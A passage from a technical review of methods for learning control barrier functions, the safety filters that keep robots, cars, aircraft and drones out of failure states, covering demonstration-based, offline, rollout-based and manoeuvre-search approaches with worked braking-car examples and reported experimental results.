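In the 2024 simulations, networks trained with 8 agents controlled up to 1,024 agents. With 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision in both linear-dynamics environments tested. For a realistic model of a small drone, the figure was above 55%, compared with under 10% for the earlier version. As the agents became more densely packed, safety declined less than progress toward the goals, because the nominal controller could not resolve deadlocks when agents blocked one another. Varying the gain between 0.1 and 10 made little difference, but a gain of 0.01 kept agents from reaching their goals and a gain of 100 caused collisions.

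In *VertexCBF*, Derajić and colleagues took a simpler approach for a robot among a few pedestrians. They trained one barrier for a single robot and a single pedestrian, evaluated it for each pedestrian in view, and merged the results into one constraint. The robot avoided collisions in all ten trials, in which one or two people deliberately walked into its path. But even if the barrier is valid for each pair, satisfying it for all pairs at once can require more than the motors can deliver. They therefore had to let the filter violate the constraint, with a penalty, and the invariance guarantee does not hold during a violation.

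## Training from demonstrations and other fixed datasets

The loss in the previous section requires safe states, unsafe states and suitable actions. Recordings of competent driving, for example, contain plenty of safe states and the driver's actions, but no crashes. Engineers often can't collect the missing data because testing a partly trained barrier on a real machine may wreck the machine. The methods below differ mainly in where they get unsafe samples instead.

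### Surrounding the data with artificial failures

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) construct a control barrier function in four steps, using known system dynamics and state-action pairs from an expert. The pairs need not form whole trajectories.

1. Draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every expert state. The union of the balls, $D$, is the region that the data cover. It must contain no failures, so the engineer shrinks $\epsilon$ or drops expert states that lie too close to one.
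2. Wrap $D$ in a layer of fixed width and fill the layer with samples, on a grid or at random. Training treats them all as failures. They need no actions, because the only requirement there is that $h$ be negative.
3. Select the expert states that lie deep enough inside $D$, and require $h$ to be clearly positive only at those.
4. Require the decrease condition at every expert state, with the expert's own action inserted.

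The artificial failures keep the certified set inside $D$, where data support it, but many of them are harmless states. If the recordings cover cars between 1 and 10 units from the wall, for example, the layer includes a car 11 units away at walking pace. Robey and colleagues therefore allow the engineer to leave out artificial failures in any region from which every route to a real failure passes through the certified set. Suppose the car's top speed is 3, it can always stop within 4.5 units, and the certified set contains every possible speed at distances between 8 and 10. A car further away cannot reach the wall without first entering the certified set, and from there the filter keeps it safe.

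Step 3 leaves a gap between the safe and failure samples in which $h$ can change sign. As the previous section noted, $h$ must be steep if these samples lie close together, and a steep function needs more closely spaced samples (see the section on checking sampled states). To keep the slope at or below $L$, the inner subset contains only expert states at least $(m_s+m_f)/L$ from the layer.

The steps give an optimisation problem:

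$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_h\ \lVert h\rVert \quad \text{subject to}\quad & h(x_i) \ge m_s && \text{at inner expert states},\\
& h(x_j) \le -m_f && \text{in the layer},\\
& \nabla h(x_i)\cdot\big(f(x_i)+g(x_i)u_i\big) + \gamma h(x_i) \ge m_d && \text{at all expert pairs},
\end{aligned}
$$

together with upper limits on how fast $h$ and the left-hand side of the decrease condition may change between samples.

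If $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, like Müller and colleagues' barrier, all three requirements are linear in the weights. Without the limits on slope, the problem is then *convex*, so a standard solver finds the best weights or shows that no weights meet the requirements. Robey and colleagues compute the slopes afterwards. If the slopes are too large, they adjust the margins and solve again. For a neural network the problem is not convex, so they turn the requirements into hinge penalties, add the squared size of the weights, and train by gradient descent as before.

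### What the expert should demonstrate

In the previous section's example, a driver coasts at $d=2.5$, $s=2$, and the loss penalizes a valid barrier as a result. More data from coasting drivers would not fix this. A coasting car approaches the wall at constant speed, so any $h$ that increases with distance must fall along its path. Near the edge of the certified set, the decrease condition allows $h$ to fall only very slowly, so coasting violates it.

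A driver who brakes is more useful, and one who brakes harder is more useful still. For example, the cautious barrier $h = d - s^2/1.2$ is right for a car with 60% of the braking power. At speed 2, a driver braking at 80% raises $h$ at a rate of 0.67, and one braking fully raises it at 1.33, so the second driver satisfies the condition with twice the margin for the same function. Robey and colleagues state the general rule that experts should show how to move away from the unsafe set, because this increases $\dot h$ without making $h$ steeper. Machines with strong actuators also have an advantage, because they can turn away from danger more directly.

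The ideal demonstrator therefore sometimes approaches the wall and then brakes hard, which provides examples exactly where the decrease condition is hardest to meet. If the demonstrator never comes near the wall, the data contain no examples of recovery, and the certified set ends where the data end.

### The planar system and the two aircraft

Robey and colleagues designed their planar experiment to follow this advice. The system has two state variables, and it is safe as long as neither exceeds 1. The expert is a tracking controller whose output passes through a filter with a hand-written barrier. The expert follows circles of radius 0.267, 0.3 and 0.333 around the origin, sampled at 80 points each. It also follows short radial paths towards these circles, from radius 0.467 inwards and from 0.133 outwards, which show how to return from either edge. The artificial failures lie on circles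 of radius 0.1 and 0.5.

The barrier is a weighted sum of 200 *random Fourier features*, cosine waves with random directions and offsets. The margins are 0.1 for safe samples, 0.3 for failures and 0.01 for the decrease condition. $h$ therefore has to fall by 0.4 between the outermost safe samples at 0.333 and the artificial failures at 0.5, an average slope of 2.4 over that distance.

The solver found a barrier whose certified set is a ring between radius 0.233 and 0.4. The filter did not change a circular path of radius 0.3, and it brought other paths back to the ring, including some that began well outside the data. Robey and colleagues then tested the conditions of their theorem, which extends the three requirements from the samples to every state between them, and all the conditions held. But the certified set is tiny. It leaves out even the origin, although the hand-written barrier used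 to generate the demonstrations covers the whole safe region.

The second experiment is closer to a real task. Two aircraft fly in two dimensions and must stay at least 0.5 apart. Each has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes six state variables in total. The controller sets each aircraft's speed and turning rate. The minimum speed is 0.1, so neither can stop. The barrier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units.

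Robey and colleagues trained two barrier functions to keep two aircraft apart, each on a different dataset. One dataset came from a predictive controller with a hand-derived barrier, run from 400 random starting states. The other came from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game with no automatic help. In the tests, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, and would have collided under the unfiltered controller. Both learned barriers kept them apart in every run. The hand-derived barrier let the aircraft pass closer, so the learned ones were more cautious than necessary.

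It is encouraging that the human data worked, because people are the most readily available experts. But the experiment provides little evidence about the construction itself. The unsafe samples came from separations below 0.55 and the safe ones from separations between 1.5 and 2.5. Choosing either range depends on already knowing the required separation, and neither uses a layer around the data. Robey and colleagues describe the runs as experimental validation of forward invariance, but symmetric head-on encounters are a small part of a six-dimensional state space. They verified the theorem's conditions only for the planar system, which used no neural network. For the network, they note that sampling after training was the only general way they knew to bound how fast its gradient changes.

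### Inferring what the experts avoided

Some failures are hard to define mathematically. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the example of tailgating, which drivers avoid without a formula for it. They assume that the engineer has the dynamics, a nominal policy, and demonstrations by experts who pursue the same goal as that policy but avoid failures. They then use *inverse constraint learning* to look for states that the nominal policy visits and the experts do not.

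The method trains a constraint function $c$ alongside the barrier. At first $c$ is zero everywhere, so every state counts as safe, and the nominal policy drives straight into the obstacle. Training then adjusts $c$ to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{filtered runs}} \big(1-c(x)\big)^2 + \sum_{\text{experts}} \big(1+c(x)\big)^2.$$

The value of $c$ ends up near 1 at states that appear only in the policy's runs, near $-1$ at states that appear only in the experts' runs, and near 0 at states that the policy and the experts visit equally often. The method then simulates the nominal policy from new starting states, labels a state unsafe if $c$ reaches a threshold there, and trains a barrier on these labels with the usual three terms. Running the nominal policy behind the new filter produces the data for the next round.

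The car's state $d=3$, $s=3$ appears in the runs of an accelerating policy but never in those of experts who stop in time, so the method labels it unsafe although the car hasn't hit anything yet. An engineer who marks only crashes as unsafe would miss this state. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that, under ideal conditions, the inferred unsafe set is exactly the complement of the maximal safe set. The proof requires experts who carry out several tasks under the same constraint, or who vary their behaviour as widely as the constraint allows.

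Real experts also avoid states for reasons other than safety. If they slow down early for comfort, the method treats ordinary speeds as dangerous. In Yang and Sibai's simplest test, a point robot crossed a room with a round obstacle. The experts stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint marked the far corners of the room as unsafe.

They compared their method with a later method from Robey's group, which labels the outermost recorded states as unsafe instead of sampling a layer around them, and with a barrier trained on true labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

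| System | Outermost states unsafe | Inferred constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Steered car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai call their results comparable to those with true labels, which is fair for the first three systems, but the quadrotor crashed eleven times as often. Part of the gap arose because, to save time, they replaced the barrier with a search over a grid of actions in all but the last round. When they retrained the barrier in every round, the quadrotor's crash rate fell to 9.3%, and training took about 25% longer.

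Another weakness is that performance depends heavily on the threshold on $c$. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems, and suggest trying a range of values on validation data. Scoring those trials by collisions would require someone to recognise a collision, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can define the failure set.

### Learning from positions alone

Recordings from a camera or a motion tracker often contain no actions at all. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a barrier from such data by modifying *adversarial imitation*. In that technique, a learner practises a task while a second function, the discriminator, learns to tell its behaviour from the expert's. The learner receives a reward for behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's,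 so the two improve together. Vishwakarma and colleagues restrict the discriminator to the form

$$q(x,x') = h(x') - h(x) + \eta\,h(x).$$

The quantity $q$ is the amount by which a step from $x$ to $x'$ satisfies the discrete-time decrease condition. It depends only on two consecutive states, so computing it doesn't require the action. Training raises $q$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the learner's. Further terms push $h$ above zero at the expert's states and below zero at the learner's, and keep $q$ from becoming too steep.

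They trained the system in simulation and tested it on a tenth-scale race car. The expert had driven in an empty room, but the test rooms contained obstacles. Over 20 trials, two standard imitation methods collided 10 and 6 times and never reached the goal. With the barrier, neither collided. The version that plans ahead, using $q$ to score its plans, reached the goal in 13 trials. The version with a directly trained policy reached it only once, which makes its lack of collisions less impressive. In simulation, a third standard method also avoided every collision without the barrier.

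The barrier's inputs are the car's position and a flag for whether an obstacle occupies that position. Experts never drive into an obstacle but an unskilled learner sometimes does, so the flag helps to separate them wherever the obstacle is. This makes the transfer to new rooms less surprising. The inputs don't include speed, which may be acceptable for a small car whose planner sets the speed directly, but would not be for the braking car.

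The method also treats everything the learner does as unsafe, which is reasonable early in training but becomes less accurate as the learner improves. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier can suppress safe behaviour when the experts show only a few ways of doing the task.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Inverse constraint learning and discriminative barriers both produce unsafe samples by running a policy in a simulator. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) uses only a fixed set of safe demonstrations. It trains the barrier to keep the system *in distribution*, meaning in states like those in the data. Its only assumption about the data is that failure was still avoidable from every recorded state, including failure that would have come after the recording ended.

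Castañeda and colleagues first train a *behavioural cloning* model, which estimates how likely the demonstrators were to choose each action in a given state. At every recorded state, they draw random actions and keep those to which the model assigns a low probability. A dynamics model, learned from the data if necessary, predicts the state that each of these actions would lead to one time step later, and these predicted states serve as the unsafe samples. Predicting only one step ahead keeps them close to the data, which makes the boundary between safe and unsafe samples more precise. The loss has the usual three terms, with the decrease condition imposed on every recorded action so that the filter permits as much of the demonstrated behaviour as possible.

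In the navigation test, a robot crosses a simulated room with a square obstacle in the middle, using only overhead images as input. The data are 5,000 short runs of random actions, excluding any that hit the obstacle or left the room. A simple controller that heads straight for its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision or out of bounds. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.28%. In a driving simulator, the figure fell from 81% to 1.6% (covered in a later section).

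A simpler way to stay in distribution is to block unlikely actions without a barrier. In the navigation test, the strictest version of this method left the robot in violation 2.5% of the time. It also changed the controller's actions more than the barrier did, with squared changes totaling 189 against 109. The method considers only the present step, whereas a barrier can respond earlier, when each action still looks normal but the path leads out of the data. Another alternative, which trained several dynamics models and avoided actions on which they disagreed, hardly reduced violations. Each figure comes from only 20 simulations, and Castañeda and colleagues state that nothing guarantees the system will remain in distribution.

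### Penalising high values away from the data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, also distrust unfamiliar states but avoid labelling them. Their data contain both safe and unsafe trajectories, with a label on each state, so the ordinary loss terms already have real failures to work with. Beyond the usual three terms, most versions of their loss include one that discourages $h$ from changing much in a single step or one that requires recorded actions leading into failure to violate the decrease condition. The new ingredient, which makes the result a *Conservative Control Barrier Function*, is

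$$L_c = w_c \cdot \underset{\text{safe states } x}{\text{average}}\ \ \tau \ln \sum_{v} \exp\!\left(\frac{h(x'_v)}{\tau}\right),$$

where each $x'_v$ is the state that a learned dynamics model predicts after a random action $v$. The expression is a smooth version of the maximum, and $\tau$ sets how smooth. Suppose three random actions lead to states where $h$ is 1, 0 and $-1$. With $\tau = 0.7$, about 77% of the downward push falls on the first, 18% on the second and 4% on the third. So the term mainly lowers high values around the data, and the ordinary terms hold up the values at recorded states.

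The idea comes from *conservative Q-learning*, which lowers the estimated rewards of untried actions and also raises those of recorded actions. Tabbara and Sibai left out the second step, which raised average collisions in their image-based navigation task from 1.3% to 46.7% when they included it.

The comparison includes the same barrier without $L_c$ and an in-distribution barrier. Each barrier was tested with several nominal policies. In the image task, two policies imitate the recordings and a third steers towards the goal. In Swimmer and Hopper, a simulated creature should move fast but stay under a speed limit. The cost in these two tasks is the number of time steps over the limit divided by 20, averaged over five policies.

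| Test | No filter | Without $L_c$ | In-distribution barrier | With $L_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, imitating policies: collisions | 29% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Images, goal-seeking policy: collisions | not given | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Swimmer: cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| Hopper: cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.31 |

The conservative term helps in every row. It made no difference in a simpler navigation task that used positions instead of images, where the barriers avoided every collision with or without it. In the Swimmer row, two of the three learned filters led to more frequent violations of the limit than using no filter, so a learned filter can do harm.

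"Safe" has a loose meaning in the last two rows because Tabbara and Sibai count any cost below 1 as safe. A cost of 0.59 still means about twelve time steps over the limit in a run. The best results are also not due to the filter alone. With no filter, a policy that imitated only the safe recordings had costs of 0.12 on Swimmer and 0.03 on Hopper. Adding the conservative barrier lowered the Swimmer cost to 0.03 but raised the Hopper cost to 0.05. *FISOR*, an offline reinforcement-learning method that first estimates which states are recoverable, had costs of 0.01 and 0.03 but earned almost no reward.

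### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Avoiding unfamiliar states makes sense because the learned barrier and the learned dynamics are both unreliable there. But a state can be unfamiliar just because nobody had a reason to visit it. Suppose every recorded driver brakes gently at $d=3$, $s=2$. Accelerating for 0.1 time units would bring the car to about $d=2.8$, $s=2.1$. The in-distribution method labels that state unsafe, although the car needs only 2.2 units to stop. Full braking is just as unusual in these data, so the method also labels the state it leads to unsafe. A filter trained this way may discourage full braking even in an emergency that requires it.

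Dense data make the labels contradictory. Another driver may well have passed through $d=2.8$, $s=2.1$, and training then has to push $h$ both up and down at that point. Yang and Sibai attribute the poor results of in-distribution barriers in their low-dimensional tests to this overlap, and Tabbara and Sibai give the same explanation for their navigation task. In that task, with positions as input and the in-distribution filter applied, the imitating policies reached the goal in fewer than 10% of runs, and the goal-seeking policy collided in every run.

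Tabbara and Sibai tested an extreme form of the labelling rule, which marks the result of every random action as unsafe, however likely the action was. Average cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to between 6.6 and 6.9 with one on Swimmer, and from 0.74 to between 1.0 and 1.9 on Hopper. A larger network didn't solve the problem. This is strong evidence against careless labelling, but weaker evidence against avoiding the unfamiliar, because the extreme rule also marks the results of familiar actions as unsafe.

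Castañeda and colleagues' navigation data probably explain much of why the method worked so well for them. Their recorded robot moved at random, and they discarded only runs that broke a rule. Near the obstacle, the actions missing from the data were therefore mostly dangerous, as the method assumes. Tabbara and Sibai's recorded robot was heading for a goal, so its data also lacked harmless actions that led elsewhere. Whether the method suits a dataset therefore depends on why the demonstrators left actions out.

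*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) proposes a compromise for datasets in which only some states are labelled. In principle, an unlabelled state that isn't itself a failure is safe if some action leads from it into the certified set. With a learned barrier, this test can go wrong because the next state may also be unfamiliar, and a positive $h$ is weak evidence of safety there. The method therefore accepts a state as safe only if some action leads to a state that is both familiar and certified. Unlike the in-distribution rule, this can count an unfamiliar state as safe if it is next to familiar safe ones.

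If the engineer can write down a margin function, such as the distance to an obstacle, unfamiliar states need no labels. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) object in *V-OCBF* that the earlier methods stay too close to the data distribution and never consider how the system might drift towards failure. They train $h$ at each recorded state towards the smaller of the margin there and $h$ at the next recorded state. Low margins late in a recording therefore lower $h$ at the states that led to them, without a dynamics model. A later section derives this kind of rule from reachability.

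Applied directly, the rule would estimate the average outcome of the recorded behaviour, including that of bad drivers. If some drivers at $d=3$, $s=2$ stopped in time and others hit the wall, the average would undervalue the state. Tayal and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric loss, which penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. This moves $h$ towards the best outcomes in the data without estimating the outcomes of actions that nobody tried.

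They compared the methods on a simulated steered car with one obstacle. The nominal policy, which imitates the data, stayed safe in only 49% of episodes. Robey and colleagues' method raised this to 92.5%, in-distribution barriers to 92.9%, conservative barriers to 93.6% and their own method to 98.3%. The first three results are close, so the in-distribution method's failures elsewhere may be largely due to the data and tuning. Their own method had the advantage of the margin function, which in-distribution barriers do not use.

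The filter still needs a dynamics model at run time to calculate $\dot h$, and Tayal and colleagues learn one from the same data. Replacing it with the true dynamics raised the safe share only from 98.3% to 99.5%. Using the learned model during training as well lowered the safe share to 94.6%, because training then relied on predictions for actions outside the data. But if training avoids those actions and no recorded driver ever braked hard, $h$ will classify a state as unsafe when only hard braking can prevent a crash.

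## Training from simulated rollouts

If no recorded driver braked hard, a fixed dataset can't show what hard braking would have achieved. With a simulator, an engineer can test it by starting the car at $d=3$, $s=2$, running some policy, and checking whether the car hits the wall. Engineers call such a run a *rollout*. Rollouts remove the need to guess which states are safe, because if the policy avoids a crash from a given state, the rollout shows that the state is safe.

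The safe labels in *GCBF+* come from simulated rollouts, but they don't record how close the robot came to a collision, which would be useful for learning a barrier function.

### The worst margin as a barrier

In 2023, So and colleagues introduced *policy neural barriers*, which keep this information. They start from a margin function $\ell(x)$, negative in failure and zero or above elsewhere. For the car, $\ell = d$. As in the evasive-manoeuvre recipe of Ames and colleagues, they simulate from state $x$ onwards and record the lowest margin ever met, but with any policy $\pi$ that respects the input limits:

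$$V^\pi(x) = \inf_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x,\quad u_t=\pi(x_t).$$

This *policy value* satisfies two inequalities:

$$V^\pi(x) \le \ell(x), \qquad \nabla V^\pi(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\pi(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

The first holds because the run includes its starting moment. The second holds because starting the run a moment later removes some early margins and adds no new ones, so the lowest margin cannot fall.

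$V^\pi$ therefore satisfies both barrier conditions. It is negative at failure states because $\ell$ is negative there. Where $V^\pi \ge 0$, the action $\pi(x)$ gives $\dot V^\pi \ge 0 \ge -\gamma V^\pi$ for any gain $\gamma$. The proof does not require $\pi$ to be a good policy. The second condition can also be met within the input limits, because $\pi(x)$ is an action the policy outputs.

The argument requires $V^\pi$ to be differentiable, but the lowest margin over a run can have kinks where two moments tie for the lowest.

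For an approaching car, a policy that brakes at half strength gives the familiar $h = d - s^2$, and full braking gives $d - s^2/2$. At $d=3$, the half-braking barrier certifies speeds up to 1.73 and the full-braking one up to 2.45. The ratio of these speeds is the same at every distance, so half braking certifies 71% of the approaching states in the maximal safe set, measured by area. A policy that coasts hits the wall from any positive speed. Its value is still a valid barrier, but it certifies only cars that are standing still or moving away, which makes it too restrictive to be useful.

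The policy used to construct the barrier can differ from the nominal policy that the filter corrects. With $h = d - s^2$, a driver may accelerate as long as half braking could still prevent a crash. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe neural barriers as efficient to compute but reliant on a nominal controller. The coasting example shows how much the barrier depends on the choice of that controller.

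### Fitting the network

A rollout has to end, while the definition covers all future time. So and colleagues split the minimum at the end of the rollout, time $T$, and let the network estimate the rest. They store the starting state, the lowest margin up to $T$ and the final state, and train the network to reduce

$$L = \Big(V_\theta(x_0) - \min\big\{\min_{0\le t\le T}\ell(x_t),\ V_\theta(x_T)\big\}\Big)^2.$$

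Suppose the car starts at $d=5$, $s=2$ and brakes at half strength for one time unit. It ends at $d=3.25$, $s=1.5$. The lowest distance so far is 3.25, but a correct network gives $3.25 - 1.5^2 = 1$ at the final state, because the car has not stopped yet. The target is therefore 1, which matches $5 - 2^2$. This loss has no safe labels and no decrease term, and training needs only a simulator. (The filter still needs $f$ and $g$ when it runs.)

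A constant also fits the training target if it is below every recorded margin, because the target then equals the constant. The same collapse to a constant emptied the certified sets in the *VertexCBF* experiments.

So and colleagues prevent it with a discount rate $\lambda$:

$$V^\pi_\lambda(x) = \inf_{t\ge0}\Big\{\int_0^t \lambda e^{-\lambda \tau}\,\ell(x_\tau)\,d\tau + e^{-\lambda t}\,\ell(x_t)\Big\}.$$

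Each quantity in the braces is a weighted average of the margins up to time $t$. At $\lambda=0$ all the weight is on the last margin, which recovers $V^\pi$, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves only the present margin. The training target now mixes the margins from the rollout with the network's estimate at the end of the rollout. If the network outputs $-1$ everywhere while the margins stay near 3, then with $\lambda T = 0.1$ the target is about $-0.62$, so the constant no longer fits and training raises the network's output.

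Because the discounted value is too optimistic to be a barrier (the next section explains why), So and colleagues start with a small $\lambda$ and gradually lower it to zero.

### Making the filtered controller the next policy

The half-braking barrier leaves out 29% of the states it could certify, and a better policy would recover them. So and colleagues try to build a better policy from the filter itself. They run the old policy through the quadratic program with the new barrier, use the combination as the next policy, collect rollouts from it and train again. Where $h$ is negative, the decrease condition requires $h$ to rise, so the filter may bring the system back to safety from states in which the old policy alone would fail.

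Their theorem guarantees only that the set in which the filtered controller stays safe is no smaller than the old policy's set.

The car shows that the set may not grow at all. At $d=3$, $s=2$, half braking hits the wall, although full braking would stop the car with 1 unit to spare. The exact value $h = d-s^2$ is $-1$ here. With gain 1 the filter requires $\dot h \ge 1$, which raises the braking from 0.5 to 0.75. But the filter changes the nominal action as little as possible, so the constraint is only just met. Then $\dot h = -h$ and

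$$h(t) = -e^{-t},$$

which rises towards zero without ever reaching it. The car is braking at more than half strength, so it would come to rest within 4 time units. At rest $h$ equals $d$, and since $h$ is still negative, the car must have reached the wall first. It hits after about 2.74 time units at speed 0.25, compared with speed 1 under half braking alone. The crash is gentler, but it is still a crash.

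The same holds from every approaching state outside the set and for every gain. Where the filter requires more than full braking, $h$ rises even more slowly. The second policy therefore has the same safe set as the first, and further rounds do not enlarge it.

The measurements by So and colleagues look quite different. They started from a poor policy on a system with the same dynamics as the car, and after two rounds their barrier covered nearly the whole maximal safe set.

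The calculation assumes that the value is exact and that the constraint holds with equality, and neither is true of a trained network in a simulator. Even a small surplus can change the outcome. If the filter required $\dot h \ge -h + 0.1$, the car above would enter the certified set after about 2.4 time units, 0.18 from the wall, and would then be safe. The discount may provide such a surplus. An average of margins is never below the lowest one, so a positive $\lambda$ certifies some states from which the old policy could not stay safe, though the filter may find a way to do so. So and colleagues found in experiments that a non-zero discount helps when the policy is far from optimal, which the theorem does not predict. They leave the analysis to future work and say it is unclear whether the known convergence results for ordinary policy iteration carry over.

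### An F-16 and two drones

The main test of scale was the 16-variable F-16 model, which has three controls. The throttle does not enter the model linearly, so a simple separate controller handled it. The filter had to keep the altitude within limits while an adversarial nominal policy steered the jet nose-first at the ground. In a two-dimensional slice of the state space, the policy barrier kept the jet safe from a much larger region of starting states than the alternatives, including Liu and colleagues' method, a hand-designed candidate and a predictive controller. This slice is weak evidence about the full 16-dimensional safe set, which grid methods cannot compute for comparison.

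The iteration mattered most for two simulated quadcopters, which had 12 state variables between them. They had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid an obstacle that could move faster than they could. Their velocity controllers responded slowly, so the quadcopters had to react early. The starting policy flew them in a circle and did not account for either constraint. After two rounds, the share of starting states that led to a violation was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. When So and colleagues then repeated the task with two real drones and a walking Boston Dynamics Spot robot as the obstacle, the drones avoided the robot and stayed in range. This was a demonstration and did not measure a failure rate.

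They did not verify any of these networks, and stress that they can't claim a safety guarantee without doing so. They also warn that the method needs an accurate dynamics model.

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) tested that warning on hardware in a follow-up, *Safety on the Fly*. Their method replaces the network with a simulation of the policy, run from the current state at every control update. The lowest margin over a finite horizon is still a valid barrier if the margin always reaches its minimum before the horizon ends. On a simulated Segway, a filter with a 5-second horizon certified too many states as safe and failed. A 10-second horizon gave about the same safe region as a 30-second one.

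Simulating in time steps also causes a subtler error in the slope of $h$. For a car under full braking from speed 2.2, the true slope of $h$ with respect to speed is $-2.2$. If the simulation records the distance every 0.5 time units, the lowest recorded distance comes at time 2, and differentiating it gives a slope of $-2$, which underestimates how much full braking helps. At speed 2.3, the lowest recorded distance comes at time 2.5, and the slope of $-2.5$ overestimates how much braking helps. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the recorded margins and take its minimum, which eliminates the error for the braking car.

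A small quadcopter hit an obstacle in every run at a gain of 5 when its filter assumed its simplified model was accurate. It never collided when another version of the filter simulated 64 possible disturbances and used the worst outcome. The first filter also prevented collisions when the gain was small enough, but an engineer would have had to find that gain by trial and error.

### Searching over extreme actions

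For each sampled state, *VertexCBF* (Derajić et al., 2026) searches for the action sequence with the highest minimum margin and uses that minimum as a training label. It does not need a good policy to start from.

The search considers only the corners of the allowed action range, since the action that raises $h$ fastest is nearly always at a corner. The car's range has two corners, so there are about a million possible 20-step plans, and a computer can check them all. The range for an underwater vehicle with six controls has 64 corners, which gives about $10^{72}$ possible 40-step plans. For this vehicle, the search keeps only the 800 most promising partial plans at each step, which still requires about two million simulated steps per label.

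Discarding plans can only make a label too low, which shrinks the certified set. A short horizon is more dangerous because it makes labels too high. At $d=3$, $s=3$ the car is certain to crash, but if the search covers only one time unit, full braking still leaves the car 0.5 from the wall and the label is positive. Derajić and colleagues saw this with the underwater vehicle: when 40 steps covered only 0.8 seconds, less than the vehicle's braking time, 3.9% of certified states led to failure. With plans covering 2 to 8 seconds, at most 1.2% did. At 16 seconds the steps were so long that the simulation became inaccurate, and the certified set shrank.

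They compared these labels with those from a standard method that samples actions at random from the whole range. Each cell gives the share of certified states that led to failure, then the share of the state space that was both certified and safe when tested.

| System (state variables) | Labels from random sampling | Labels from corner search |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 0% / 8% | 0% / 22% |
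| Kinematic bicycle (4) | 0.5% / 91% | 1.2% / 91% |
| Cart-pole (4) | nothing certified | 0.2% / 32% |
| Landing rocket (7) | 56% / 2% | 1.2% / 24% |
| Quadrotor (13) | 1.2% / 91% | 1.1% / 91% |

Random sampling mostly draws moderate actions, which are rarely the best ones in an emergency. This hardly matters for the bicycle and the quadrotor, whose tasks tolerate imperfect actions, but it determines whether training works at all for the rocket and the cart-pole.

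These failure rates come from simulated tests and have no formal error bounds. The search also grows quickly with the number of controls, and Derajić and colleagues expect that a full humanoid model may require too much computation.

### Asking whether an emergency manoeuvre still exists

Simulating a short list of emergency manoeuvres takes much less computation than a tree search. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) use 22 manoeuvres for a race car: three levels of braking, each combined with six ways of steering, plus four swerves at full throttle. They simulate each one for 1.5 seconds, record its lowest clearance, and keep the largest of the 22 values. The label is positive if at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision.

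This extends the policy value to a set of policies. If each manoeuvre is a fixed policy, its value does not fall while the car follows it, so the highest of the 22 values need not fall either. The maximum of several valid barriers is also valid, except at kinks where two manoeuvres tie. If the manoeuvres were half braking and full braking, the car's label would be based on $d - s^2/2$.

Vamsi and colleagues measured how much these labels differ from ones that mark only the obstacle as unsafe. The car could no longer avoid a collision in 0.3% of states outside the obstacle at speeds below 1 metre per second, and in 4.4% at speeds above 4. Adding manoeuvres reduced the overall share from 6.5% with a single manoeuvre to 2.6% with eighteen, after which it stopped changing. This suggests the list was long enough for that car.

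The simulations use a learned dynamics model in which tyre forces depend nonlinearly on the action, which means the ordinary quadratic program does not apply. An *integral* barrier treats the current action as part of the state and lets the filter choose how fast the action changes. This rate enters the dynamics linearly, so the filter can again solve a quadratic program. The filter enforces the actuator limits strictly but may relax the barrier constraint at a penalty. The program therefore always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. To allow for errors in the network, the filter requires $h \ge 0.2$ instead of $h \ge 0$. Of the thresholds tested, 0.2 was the smallest at which no unsafe state in the validation data was classified as safe.

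In simulated tests on 200 unseen track layouts at 4 metres per second, the planner alone collided or left the track on 12 layouts, and the filtered planner on none. Completed runs rose only from 168 to 169, while stalls rose from 20 to 31, so most of the avoided crashes became stalls. A hand-written barrier based on a simpler car model was unsafe on 70 layouts, far worse than no filter. At 6 metres per second, the learned filter failed as well. The front tyres lost grip, the barrier's slope with respect to steering changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

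### When the experience has to come from a real machine

Vamsi and colleagues trained their dynamics model on random actuator settings from random starting states. This does no damage in a simulator, but on a real car it would cause expensive crashes. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it learns what is unsafe from recorded violations, because those violations must first occur.

In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) asked whether a system could learn without any safety violations during training. Their method, CRABS, starts with no dynamics model and no recorded data, only a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. It then repeats four steps.

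1. Collect data near the current policy, using the barrier to screen exploratory actions.
2. Fit several dynamics models to all the data so far.
3. Train a barrier certificate for the current policy. From every certified state, the policy's next state must also be certified according to all the models.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified.

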